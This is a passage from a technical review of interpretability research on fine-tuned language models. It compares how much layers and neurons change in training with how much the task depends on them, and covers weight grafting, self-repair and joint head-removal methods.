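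One explanation is that layers near the output receive larger gradients, so their weights change more. Billa tested this by rescaling every update so that each layer's weights changed by the same proportion. For ordinary language modelling, the slope of the change in hidden representations with depth fell from 0.131 to zero in Pythia-160M, but rose from 0.208 to 0.296 in OPT-125M. It stayed positive in Pythia-1.4B. Billa takes a slope that survives the control as a sign of structure in the model itself, but the control equalises only the weight updates. Changes from earlier layers still accumulate, which could produce a slope even if no layer were special.

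Even the largest change may be small. Zhao and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. In OLMo2-32B, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 through layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the last layer, which changed most but kept largely the same arrangement of representations.

### A direct comparison of change and importance

Li and colleagues set out to test whether the layers that change most are also the ones the task depends on. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on each of six datasets, two for each of three tasks:

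- judging whether a review is positive (SST-2 and Yelp)
- answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and CoQA)
- translating English into French (KDE4 and Tatoeba)

They measured importance in the fine-tuned models with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. To corrupt an input, they masked the words that conveyed the sentiment, the answer in the passage, or the entire English sentence, depending on the task. The metric was the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer, summed over the tokens of longer answers. They kept the 400 highest-scoring edges for each task and added up the scores in each layer.

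Li and colleagues checked the selected edges in two ways. When they set every other edge to zero, the models kept at least 90% of their performance. When they instead patched the selected edges with activations from the corrupted input, performance fell much more than when they patched 400 random edges. The table gives the fall for the selected edges and then for the random ones:

| Model | Yelp | SQuAD | KDE4 |
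|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85%, 61% | 80%, 55% | 80%, 67% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 83%, 59% | 82%, 55% | 84%, 56% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81%, 61% | 86%, 52% | 82%, 44% |
| Llama-2-7B | 81%, 58% | 84%, 52% | 79%, 54% |

Corrupting 400 random edges halved performance, which is surprising if the top 400 can nearly do the task alone. A random sample would usually include none of the top 400, because 400 edges are about 0.1% of the total in Llama-3.2-1B, by the edge count that Wu and Barez give for the same architecture. One possible reason for the drop is what Li and Janson call spoofing, if corrupted activations mislead later components more than zeros do. In that case, part of the drop for the selected edges also comes from spoofing rather than from losing something the task needs.

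#### Where the important edges were

To measure how concentrated importance was, Li and colleagues divided each layer's total by the sum over all *L* layers, which gives a share *p*<sub>l</sub>, and computed the normalised entropy:

$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{1}{\log_2 L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}p_l\log_2 p_l$$

This measure is 1 if importance is spread evenly over the layers and 0 if it is all in one. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, which in a 16-layer model such as Llama-3.2-1B would correspond to an even spread over about three and about eight layers. The changes in attention patterns were more evenly spread in every case, but this is partly due to how the two were measured. The importance totals include only the top 400 edges, so a layer whose edges all fall just below that cutoff counts as zero, whereas the attention measure averages over every head.

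Measured by CKA between the base and fine-tuned models, hidden representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, in all four models and on all six datasets. Predictions from the logit lens also improved mostly in later layers. The layers whose attention patterns changed most varied with the model and the task, and were often not the layers with the most important edges. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of an internal change is only weakly correlated with causal relevance.

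#### How far the result goes

The claim of a weak correlation rests on comparing plots, since the paper reports no correlation coefficient between the layer profiles. The comparison also uses layer totals, which can't show whether a few heads changed in ways that matter while most of the layer's change was in directions that don't affect the answer.

Some mismatch was to be expected because CKA at a late layer also reflects changes from all the earlier layers, while an edge score measures the effect of one connection. A fairer test would give each layer the same input in both models and measure only the change in what that layer adds to it.

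Edge scores also reflect abilities the model had before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on CoQA improved its performance on that dataset by only 6%, so most of the components it uses to answer were presumably already in place. Fine-tuning GPT-2 small on SQuAD improved its performance by 535%, so comparing change with importance is more informative in that case.

The models are small by current standards. The average attention divergence was roughly 7 to 10 in the layers of Llama-3.2-1B and below about 1 in those of Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models need less change because they start with richer features, but the larger model was also trained for fewer passes over the data on five of the six datasets.

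*Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Centimeter-Level Flood Depth Estimation* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to estimate the depth of floodwater from photographs. Its representations changed most in layers 13 to 22, with a minimum CKA of 0.395 at layer 17, but the water's depth became readable only in layers 23 to 38. The paper suggests that the earlier layers reorganised visual features and the later ones turned them into a number. If so, the layers that changed most did matter, but for a step that came before the depth estimate.

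*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found a closer match between change and importance in a model that controls a robot. Fine-tuning mainly changed the last third of its layers, which also contained the movement programs tied to particular locations. But the change in these layers depended more on the output format, which was discrete in one model and continuous in the other, than on the choice of tasks. A large change in late layers may therefore reflect a new output format.

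### Shared components and interference between tasks

Li and colleagues also asked whether training on one task helps or harms another that uses the same components. They fine-tuned each model on one dataset, tested it on a dataset from a different task, and compared the top 400 edges for the two datasets. Across the 24 pairs, fine-tuning almost always lowered performance on the second task. They report that the drop tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more edges, with a correlation of 0.5 in GPT-2 small.

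For Llama-2-7B, the figures in the paper's table don't support this. The rank correlation over the model's 24 pairs is about −0.2. Fine-tuning it on SQuAD lowered its performance on Tatoeba by 88%, although the two tasks shared only 3.5% of their edges. The same fine-tuning lowered its performance on Yelp by only 2%, although SQuAD and Yelp shared 47%. Overlap also isn't harmful in general. In Llama-3.2-1B, Yelp and SST-2 shared about 40% of their edges, more than any pair of different tasks did, and training on either improved performance on the other.

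To test whether the shared components cause the interference, Li and colleagues froze them and fine-tuned the rest of the model. In all nine combinations they tried, performance on the second task was between 2% and 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. This is consistent with their explanation, but freezing any large part of a model limits how much training can disrupt. They didn't freeze an equal number of random components for comparison, and they don't report how well the partly frozen models learned the first task. If those models learned less, they would probably also forget less.

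The experiment covered only Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B, and the gains are percentages of scores that were sometimes very low. For example, if ordinary fine-tuning lowers a score from 100 to 12, a 78% gain raises it only to about 21.

### Neurons that changed during safety training

Chen and colleagues compared neurons instead of layers and found that the neurons that changed most had a large effect on behaviour. They first trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to hold conversations, then trained them to be safer with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Both stages used (IA)³, which only multiplies neurons' activations by learned factors. The weights that determine what a neuron responds to and what it writes to the hidden representation stayed fixed, so each neuron could be compared before and after training.

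They ranked the neurons by the root-mean-square change in activation during safety training, using 200 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. To test the top neurons, they adapted activation patching to whole answers:

1. Run the safety-trained model on the prompt and save the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the earlier model on the same prompt, with those activations copied in.
3. Add the token that the patched model predicts to the prompt, and repeat.

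A separate model scored the answers for harmfulness, with lower scores for safer answers. These are the results on the main test set when they patched the 20,000 neurons that had changed most:

| Model | Share of all neurons | Before safety training | Patched | After safety training | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.7% | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.4% | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
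| Gemma-7B | 2.9% | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

The paper describes this as recovering over 90% of the safety performance, apparently by comparing the patched score with the final one. That comparison gives 93% for Gemma, but much of that safety was there before the patch, so it is more informative to measure how much of the gap between the unpatched and final scores the patch closed. On HarmBench, a harder set of harmful requests, it closed 71% to 82% of the gap. The conference version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, again puts the share of safety neurons at about 5%.

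Chen and colleagues found no effect when they patched the same number of random neurons in each layer, so the result doesn't depend only on which layers the neurons were in. The effect also faded quickly when they patched sets of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking. The ranking was stable across training runs, with the selected neurons overlapping by more than 95% across five random seeds. The patch hardly affected the models' ability to predict ordinary text, so it didn't make them safer simply by damaging them.

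However, the test is biased towards neurons with high scores. Patching a neuron changes its activation by the difference between the two models, which is what the score measures. A neuron that didn't change can't have an effect in this test, even if refusing harmful requests depends on it. The random neurons had mostly changed very little, so patching them barely altered the model. A stricter control would make equally large changes to other neurons.

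The activations copied into the earlier model also include the effects of changes elsewhere. In Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, most of the selected neurons were in deep layers, where their activations partly depend on what safety training changed in the layers before them. The experiment therefore shows that these activations are nearly sufficient for safer answers, but not that the neurons produce the safety behaviour themselves.

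Chen and colleagues found more direct evidence than Li and colleagues that shared components can cause interference. They trained one version of each model for safety and another for helpfulness, and found about 15,000 neurons that were among the most changed in both. Copying these neurons' activations from the helpful version of Llama-2-7B into the safe one raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 but also raised its harmfulness score by 9.7. Copying activations from the safe version into the helpful one lowered harmfulness by 12.9 and helpfulness by 3.5. Safety and helpfulness seem to require different activations from the same neurons, which may be why making a model safer can make it less helpful.

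### Why both results can be true

The most changed layer may not contain the most changed neurons, even when both rankings use the same activations. Suppose training changes five neurons in layer 10 by 1 each, and 10,000 neurons in layer 30 by 0.1 each. The total change, measured as the length of the difference vector, is √5, or about 2.2, in layer 10, and 10 in layer 30. Layer 30 therefore ranks first by total change, but the five most changed neurons are all in layer 10. If those five neurons account for the new behaviour, researchers who look only in the most changed layer will miss them.

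The two studies also had different aims, since Chen and colleagues looked for what makes one model safer than another, while Li and colleagues looked for everything a fine-tuned model uses to do a task. Activation change can be a good guide to what makes one model safer than another even if it is a poor guide to everything a model uses for a task.

The training also differed. (IA)³ changes a model only by rescaling existing neurons, so it isn't surprising that a limited set of neurons accounted for most of the effect. Li and colleagues updated every weight, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how their findings apply to models trained that way.

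### Copying weights from one model into the other

Weight grafting is a more direct test of where training stored something. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) defines a grafted model as

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \gamma\odot(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

where γ is 1 for the weights to take from the tuned model and 0 for the rest. The aim is to find the smallest set of weights that gives the base model the tuned model's performance. Unlike a copied activation, a copied weight doesn't include the results of changes in earlier layers. Weight Patching scores single components by a similar exchange.

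In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) varied which weights they grafted depending on the token being processed. They taught four models facts about 1,000 invented films, such as which two actors starred together, and tested whether a grafted model could complete a sentence with the second actor's name. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

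Using the tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except at those positions gave near-zero accuracy. The tuned models seem to retrieve a fact in two ways, by adding it to the representation of the actor's name or by looking it up just before answering. In some models and sentences, either way was enough on its own, so a fact can have more than one location.

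Nief and colleagues also separated learning a fact from learning the form of the task. They trained one model on the facts they would test, and another on sentences of the same form that didn't teach it those facts. They then copied weights from the first model into the second at the last token. In Gemma and Llama 3, most of the accuracy came from the attention output matrices and the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers. These layers usually change most, so here the change and the fact were in roughly the same place. But comparing the first model with the base model would also have picked up what it learned about the form of the sentences.

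Grafts of whole layers have been less conclusive. When Zhao and colleagues replaced blocks of layers in a base model with blocks from its instruction-trained version, replacing the middle layers gave the best results, although the last layers had changed most. But the effects were tiny. In OLMo2-13B, replacing the first or last fifth lowered the MMLU score by 0.001 or 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses a more thorough design, grafting a block of layers from a reasoning model into an instruction-tuned model and shifting the block's position two layers at a time. This design could also test whether a graft's effect correlates with how much the copied layers changed.

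A successful graft is better evidence than a failed one, since a graft can also fail because the copied weights depend on other changes that were not copied. Nief and colleagues noticed that their grafted models sometimes gave most of the probability to common words such as "the".

#### Where training works best

Zhao and colleagues also trained LoRA weights in one part of the model at a time. In OLMo2-7B, training an upper-middle block gave 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% for training all layers. In OLMo2-1B, training only the top fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19%. They tried several blocks and highlighted the best, which probably exaggerates the gain. Still, concentrating training on the layers that change most in ordinary training evidently worked poorly.

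*Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) had more success with choosing layers by how much they change. After an initial training run, it ranks layers by the size of their weight updates, then adds new weights to the highest-ranked ones. Weight updates are a more local measure than hidden-representation change, which includes changes passed on from earlier layers. Expanding the top nine or ten layers worked as well as expanding all of them, but this doesn't by itself show that a different nine or ten would have done worse.

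The best layer to train can differ from the layer where ordinary training puts an ability. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) compared the two for a training method that estimates gradients from forward passes alone. It trained the full model, then kept one layer's updates and restored all the other layers to their original weights. The layer that preserved the most performance varied with the task and could differ from the layer that did best when trained alone.

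### Changes in connections

Training can also change the connections between components without changing which components matter. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, tracked these changes while training models on five kinds of mathematics problem that the models initially did poorly on. At each checkpoint, they selected the top 5% of edges using a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

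Fine-tuning changed the circuit's edges two to three times as much as its components, relative to the initial circuit. Most of the added and removed edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little. This supports Li and colleagues' finding that large changes to representations in late layers need not coincide with important changes in how the model does a task. The results differ from those of earlier studies of tasks that models could already do well, in which fine-tuning mostly strengthened existing circuits or added a few components.

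Edges appear to change more than components partly because of how changes are counted. If training replaces nine of a head's ten edges in the circuit, the head itself is still there. Méloux and colleagues also found that resampling the prompts alone can change edge sets considerably, so some of the apparent change may be noise.

Wang and colleagues then gave more LoRA capacity to the layers whose edges had changed most. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.46% over standard LoRA with a similar number of trained weights. The gain is modest, but it suggests that a change in estimated importance is a useful guide to where a model is adapting.

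## When components back each other up

Even an exact measurement of every single-component effect can be misleading about a set of components, because the parts of a model interact.

Suppose heads A and B both supply the right answer, and either one is enough. Let *a* and *b* be 1 when the head is intact and 0 when a researcher has removed it, and let the logit difference be

$$F = 4(a + b - ab)$$

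| Heads removed | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | – |
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | −4 |

Each head has a single-component effect of zero, so an accurate ranking by that effect would put both at the bottom, next to heads that do nothing. Gradients don't help, because the slope with respect to *a* is 4(1 − *b*), which is zero while B is intact. The gradient estimate of each head's effect is exact here, so this problem is separate from the errors due to curvature.

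Adding up single effects can also overstate the combined effect. If the answer needs both heads, so that *F* = 4*ab*, removing either head or both lowers *F* by 4, but the single effects add up to 8. EAP-IG would give each head a score of −2 in both cases, so its scores wouldn't show whether the model needs both heads or only one of them.

### Self-repair

Both heads in this example are always active, but a backup can also contribute little until another component fails. Wang and colleagues found backup heads of this second kind in GPT-2 small, and later researchers call the general phenomenon self-repair.

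In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how components back each other up in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts. For each attention layer, they calculated the direct effect, the amount the layer's own output adds to the logit of the token the model ranks first. They then ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, and measured how far that logit fell.

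Ablating a layer should lower the logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since later layers also lose whatever they use from it. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top-ranked token, lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. These responses were strongest at middle depths, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

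Backup between layers can reverse their ranking under ablation. Suppose one layer adds 2 to the logit, and later layers make up 70% of the drop when it is removed. Another layer adds 1, and nothing replaces it. Ablation then gives an effect of 0.6 for the first layer and 1 for the second, so the first ranks lower even though it contributes more in the intact model. This ranking correctly identifies which layer the model can better do without, but it is a poor guide to which layer normally produces the answer.

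Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found backup behavior in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would reward robustness.

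#### Repair of single heads

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect when they ablated one head at a time on ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

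*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that a single percentage for a head would be misleading. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token was not clearly related to the result of ablation.

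Self-repair even occurred when no attention or MLP block came after the ablated head. The cause was the final layer normalisation, whose divisor *S* is proportional to the length of the residual stream. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor *S*′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

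Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss, and the logit falls by only 0.21.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation could account for about 30% of the self-repair they measured. Its contribution depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, the normalisation divisor shrank in 100% of cases under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% when they copied in the head's output from other text. Rescaling multiplies all the logits by about the same factor, so it can't change which token ranks first. This kind of repair would therefore show up in measurements of logits but not of accuracy. Relevance patching and GIM also leave it out, because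 both treat the divisor as a constant.

Another part of the repair came from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and do less cancelling when the head is removed. Only a few neurons accounted for most of this effect on any one prompt, but the set varied between prompts, so a researcher can't disable a fixed list of backup neurons before testing each head.

#### Corrections in the intact model

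Recent work suggests that some apparent self-repair involves no backup. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared each layer's update to the residual stream with the next layer's. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, neighbouring updates pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Layers further apart showed no such pattern. In OLMo 7B, the opposition between neighbouring updates was absent early in training and had begun to appear about a fifth of the way through. Changing the strength of one layer's update changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion.

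If two neighbouring updates are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first wrote. Suppose the first layer adds 2 to the logit and the second subtracts 0.4 in response. Ablating the first layer also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 1.6. Rushing and Nanda's formula counts the 0.4 difference as self-repair, although no other component has taken over the first layer's role. Patrawala and colleagues found that the actual share varies, with a layer cancelling some kinds of content almost completely and reinforcing others.

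Correction of this sort can't explain all self-repair, because Wang and colleagues first found backup heads in GPT-2 small, and GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern. But such correction is another reason to distrust scores based on how far a component moves the residual stream within its own layer, since the next layer may remove some of that movement before anything else can use it.

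### High-gradient heads that matter as a group

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) argues that redundancy makes gradient scores unreliable. Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven integers, then tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Each model had 20 components (16 heads and 4 MLP blocks). A component's gradient score was the average size of the loss gradient on its weights, adjusted for the number of weights. Ye compared this score with how much accuracy fell when the component was mean-ablated.

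The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.72 over nine training runs on reversal. On sorting it averaged only 0.27 over ten runs, and individual runs ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Zero ablation gave similar averages, 0.73 on reversal and 0.34 on sorting.

Ye then looked at the components that ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, most of them in the second of the four layers. On sorting, removing one of these lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them all together lowered it by 43.8. In one run, removing them one at a time slightly improved accuracy on average, but removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero. In another, removing them together lowered accuracy by 14 points and removing just one lowered it by an average of 9, so there was little or no sign of redundancy.

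Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict. Ye gets this figure by dividing the joint loss by the average loss for one component, but it should be compared with the sum of the individual losses. About 3.5 heads per run met the criterion, so the sum would be roughly 11 points, and the joint loss about four times as large. The average individual loss was also bound to be low, because Ye selected these components partly for their small individual effects.

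A fourfold excess is still evidence that components interact, but they may not be taking over for one another. Ye counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was right. Under this scoring, a model might still answer correctly after one small internal error but fail when several add up, even if no component compensates for another.

The study is also weak evidence that gradients overrate these components. In a separate test on sorting, Ye removed the two components whose gradient ranking was furthest above their ablation ranking, which lowered performance by 25.4 points on average. Removing the two whose gradient ranking was furthest below lowered it by 13.9 points. The results varied widely between runs, but if anything, the gradient ranking seems to have been correct about which pair mattered more. On reversal it was wrong, since removing the low-gradient pair lowered performance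 by 36.4 points and removing the high-gradient pair lowered it by 10.1, even though the overall rank correlation was much better on that task.

The score also used only gradient size, which depends on how the weights are scaled and doesn't estimate the effect of removing a component. Weight times gradient or attribution patching might have agreed better with ablation, but neither would reliably detect a group of components that back each other up, because both still estimate the effect of one change at a time. It is also unclear how far results from four-layer models trained on lists of numbers apply to large language models.

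### Random joint knockouts

The obvious remedy is to test sets of components, but there are too many sets to test them all. The 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B form about nine trillion sets of five. A greedy search instead tests each head separately and removes the one whose removal hurts performance most. It then repeats the process on the remaining heads. Choosing five heads this way takes about 5,100 tests.

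Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, reduce the number of tests by removing many heads at once. Compressed sensing is a technique for reconstructing a long list of numbers from a few measurements when nearly all the numbers are zero. Their procedure for a task such as school mathematics is:

1. Draw 100 or more random sets of heads, each containing 1% to 5% of the total, so that every head appears in about the same number of sets.
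2. For each set, zero the outputs of its heads and measure accuracy on about 100 examples.
3. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from which heads were missing.
4. Select the five heads with the most negative coefficients.

The regression is a Lasso, which sets most coefficients to exactly zero:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\ \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \Phi_{ij}x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |x_j|$$

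Here *y*<sub>i</sub> is the accuracy in test *i*, Φ<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if head *j* was missing in that test, β<sub>0</sub> is the accuracy with no heads missing, and *x*<sub>j</sub> is the estimated effect of removing head *j*. The penalty λ lets the regression estimate 1,024 effects from 100 tests, as long as only a few heads matter.

Removing the five selected heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 23 to 61 points in six Llama and Qwen models, and lowered average scores on four general tests by about one point. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points. Two of the selected heads accounted for most of the effect in that model, and removing both lowered accuracy by 35 points. Earlier work on arithmetic had identified both heads and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

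The comparison with other search methods in Llama-3.1-8B also bears on how far a ranking of single heads can be trusted. The table gives the change in performance, in percentage points, after removing the five heads that each method chose:

| Task | Greedy search, 5,120 tests | Ranking of single heads, 1,024 tests | Random knockouts, 100 or 200 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −55.4 | −47.9 | −48.4 |
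| MBPP (programming) | −20.0 | −17.0 | −16.0 |
| Swearing | −87.5 | −59.9 | −85.4 |
| Rhyming | −59.3 | −43.4 | −34.5 |

The ranking of single heads uses real ablations, so it contains no gradient error. The greedy search still found a more damaging set on every task, presumably in part because it accounted for heads that became important after others were removed. The difference in damage was modest for mathematics and programming and much larger for swearing and rhyming.

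Bair and colleagues report needing up to 50 times fewer tests than the greedy search, but that figure doesn't include tuning. They recommend trying three numbers of random sets and three set sizes, then keeping the combination that selects the heads whose disabling does the most damage. Running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 tests, more than testing every head once. The exact list of selected heads is also unstable. With 100 tests, the method recovered on average only half of the top two heads from the single-head ranking, and a third of the top five.

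The method removes heads jointly, but it isn't designed to find backups. The regression assumes that effects add up and treats interactions as noise. If each test removes a random 2% of the heads, two particular heads are missing together in about one test in 2,500. With 100 tests, heads A and B from the opening example would almost certainly never be missing together, and both would get a coefficient near zero. Removing more heads per test would make them missing together more often, but removing too many ruins the model's performance on everything.

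A related method, ProxySPEX, does estimate interactions. Removing the five heads it selected lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by 41.9 points, compared with 41.1 for the five selected using random knockouts. Interactions may still matter, because ProxySPEX had a tenth of its usual number of tests and searched only three layers. The study didn't compare these results with gradient scores, so it is unclear whether attribution patching would have found the same heads with less computation.

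### Learning which components to patch together

Gradients can help to find interacting components if a researcher computes them repeatedly as the set changes. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, give each component a mask *m*<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1 and mix its current output with its output on a contrasting prompt:

$$\bar{h}_i = (1 - m_i)\,f_i(\bar{g}_i) + m_i\,h'_i$$

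The first term is what the component computes from its current input, which already reflects any patches to earlier components. The second contains its saved output from the other prompt. A mask of 0 leaves the component alone, and a mask of 1 patches it completely. Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks to minimise

$$\frac{1}{1 + \ell(m)} + \lambda_1\sum_i m_i + \lambda_2\sum_i m_i(1 - m_i)$$

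where ℓ is the effect that the researcher wants to maximise. The λ<sub>1</sub> term keeps the set small, and the λ<sub>2</sub> term pushes each mask towards 0 or 1. Both penalties grow during the search, which stops once few enough masks are above 0.5.

All the masks start at 0.5. In the example of the two interchangeable heads, the slopes with respect to *a* and *b* are therefore each 2 instead of 0. The search can then pick up the effect of suppressing both heads, which can't be seen from a gradient in the intact model.

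Yan and colleagues tested the method mainly on gender bias. One prompt might be "The nurse said that", with "The man said that" as the contrast. The effect ℓ is the proportional increase in the probability of "he" relative to "she", so a rise in that ratio from 0.1 to 0.3 scores 2. They compared the learned sets with sets of the same size from a ranking of single-component effects:

| Model and components | Share patched | Single-component ranking | Learned set |
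|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, attention heads | 10% | 0.108 | 0.109 |
| GPT-2 XL, attention heads | 10% | 0.523 | 0.546 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP outputs | 5% | 84.7 | 146.4 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP outputs | 15% | 140.8 | 8,654.8 |

For attention heads, searching for sets hardly helped. The best single head in GPT-2 small already scored 0.105, and even a greedy search for a set of about 14 heads reached only 0.111. Most of the measurable effect came from one head, so interactions between heads could add little. In GPT-2 medium, learning a set took about five minutes, while the greedy search took almost 17 hours.

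The advantage was enormous for MLP outputs, but those figures are hard to interpret because the effect has no upper limit. In GPT-2 XL it reached 6.6 × 10<sup>11</sup>, which requires the probability of "she" to be practically zero, whereas an unbiased model would give the two pronouns equal probability. The search evidently found sets of components that can push the model to an extreme, but these may not be the ones that normally produce its bias. A metric that penalised moving past equal probabilities would be a better test.

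### Removing heads can improve a model

Removing a component can also raise performance, as Michel and colleagues saw in their translation model. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for this effect systematically in three models of about three billion parameters each. For each of four tasks, they removed each head in turn and selected the ten whose removal helped most. They then tested removing every pair and trio of those ten, chose the best set of up to three heads, and measured its effect on examples they hadn't used in the search.

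Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points:

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.4 → 83.5 | 89.5 → 90.9 | 68.0 → 74.3 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 82.6 → 84.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 78.7 → 81.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 75.8 → 77.1 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 71.6 → 73.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 50.4 → 52.0 | 60.4 → 62.2 | 47.8 → 53.0 |

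Some of the gains are too small to mean much alone. The MBPP test has 500 problems, so SmolLM3's gain there is eight more correct answers. But if removal made no difference, the chance of 12 gains in 12 independent comparisons would be about one in 4,000. The search could also have missed larger gains, because it only combined heads whose removal had helped when each was removed alone.

Nguyen and colleagues use a simplified attention model with three heads, trained on two tasks, to show how training can leave a model with parts that make it worse. One input feature is useful for task B, where its ideal weight is 2, and irrelevant to task A, where its ideal weight is 0. The model has to use the same weight for both tasks, so training settles on 1, which gives a squared error of 1 on each.

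They prove that training from small random starting weights concentrates each feature in one head. With probability 4/9, the head that carries the disputed feature carries neither of the features useful to only one task. In that case, removing the head reduces the error on task A to 0 but raises the error on task B to 4, which doubles the average error from 1 to 2. Keeping the head, as training did, therefore gives a lower average error, even though it hurts task A.

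Real models may not work this way. The prompt usually indicates the task, so a language model doesn't have to use one compromise for all tasks. Removing a head might also improve scores for a more superficial reason, such as making the model answer in the format the test requires. The experiments show that these heads lower the models' scores on these tests, but they don't show what the heads were doing.

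### Parts that help and parts that hinder

Many of the scores in this report discard the sign of an effect, so they rank components that help with a task alongside ones that hinder it. Llama-3.2-3B has both kinds of component for arithmetic. Removing the five heads that Bair and colleagues had selected for mathematics cut its accuracy on arithmetic problems from 68.3% to 14.7%, while Nguyen and colleagues raised it from 68.0% to 74.3% by removing a different set. Hindering components may be common. Yan and colleagues found that about half the heads or neurons in each model they studied increased the measured effect and the other half reduced it.

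Suppose that removing each of three heads alone changes the logit difference by −2.0, +1.5 and −1.0, and that the effects add up. Removing the first two, which have the largest absolute effects, lowers the logit difference by only 0.5. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the ranking had failed to find important heads. Removing the two heads with the most negative effects would lower it by 3.0.

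The best way to rank components depends on the purpose. To disable a capability, a researcher should start with the components whose removal does the most harm, as Bair and colleagues do by selecting the most negative coefficients. To improve performance, the researcher should start with those whose removal helps most. To find a circuit that reproduces the full model's behaviour, it makes sense to rank by absolute size, because the circuit has to include the components that work against the right answer.

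Even a signed ranking can mislead when one component counteracts another. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference and a later MLP cancels 75% of whatever the head writes, leaving 0.5. Removing the head lowers the logit difference by only 0.5, because the cancellation disappears too. Removing the MLP raises it by 1.5, so the MLP looks three times as important as the head and appears harmful. The two effects add up to a gain of 1.0, but removing both components lowers the logit difference by 0.5, the same as removing the head alone.

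## Testing whether the located components carry the capability

Because components interact, ranking them by their individual effects only suggests which set a capability depends on. Researchers still have to test the set as a whole, and a convincing result needs more than one kind of test.

### Four tests for a located set

If the located components carry the capability, removing them should reduce task performance more than removing matched random components. Without this comparison, a researcher may credit the ranking with damage that removing any comparable set would have caused. The random components should match the located ones in number and layer, and preferably in size. Several random sets are needed to see how much their effects vary.

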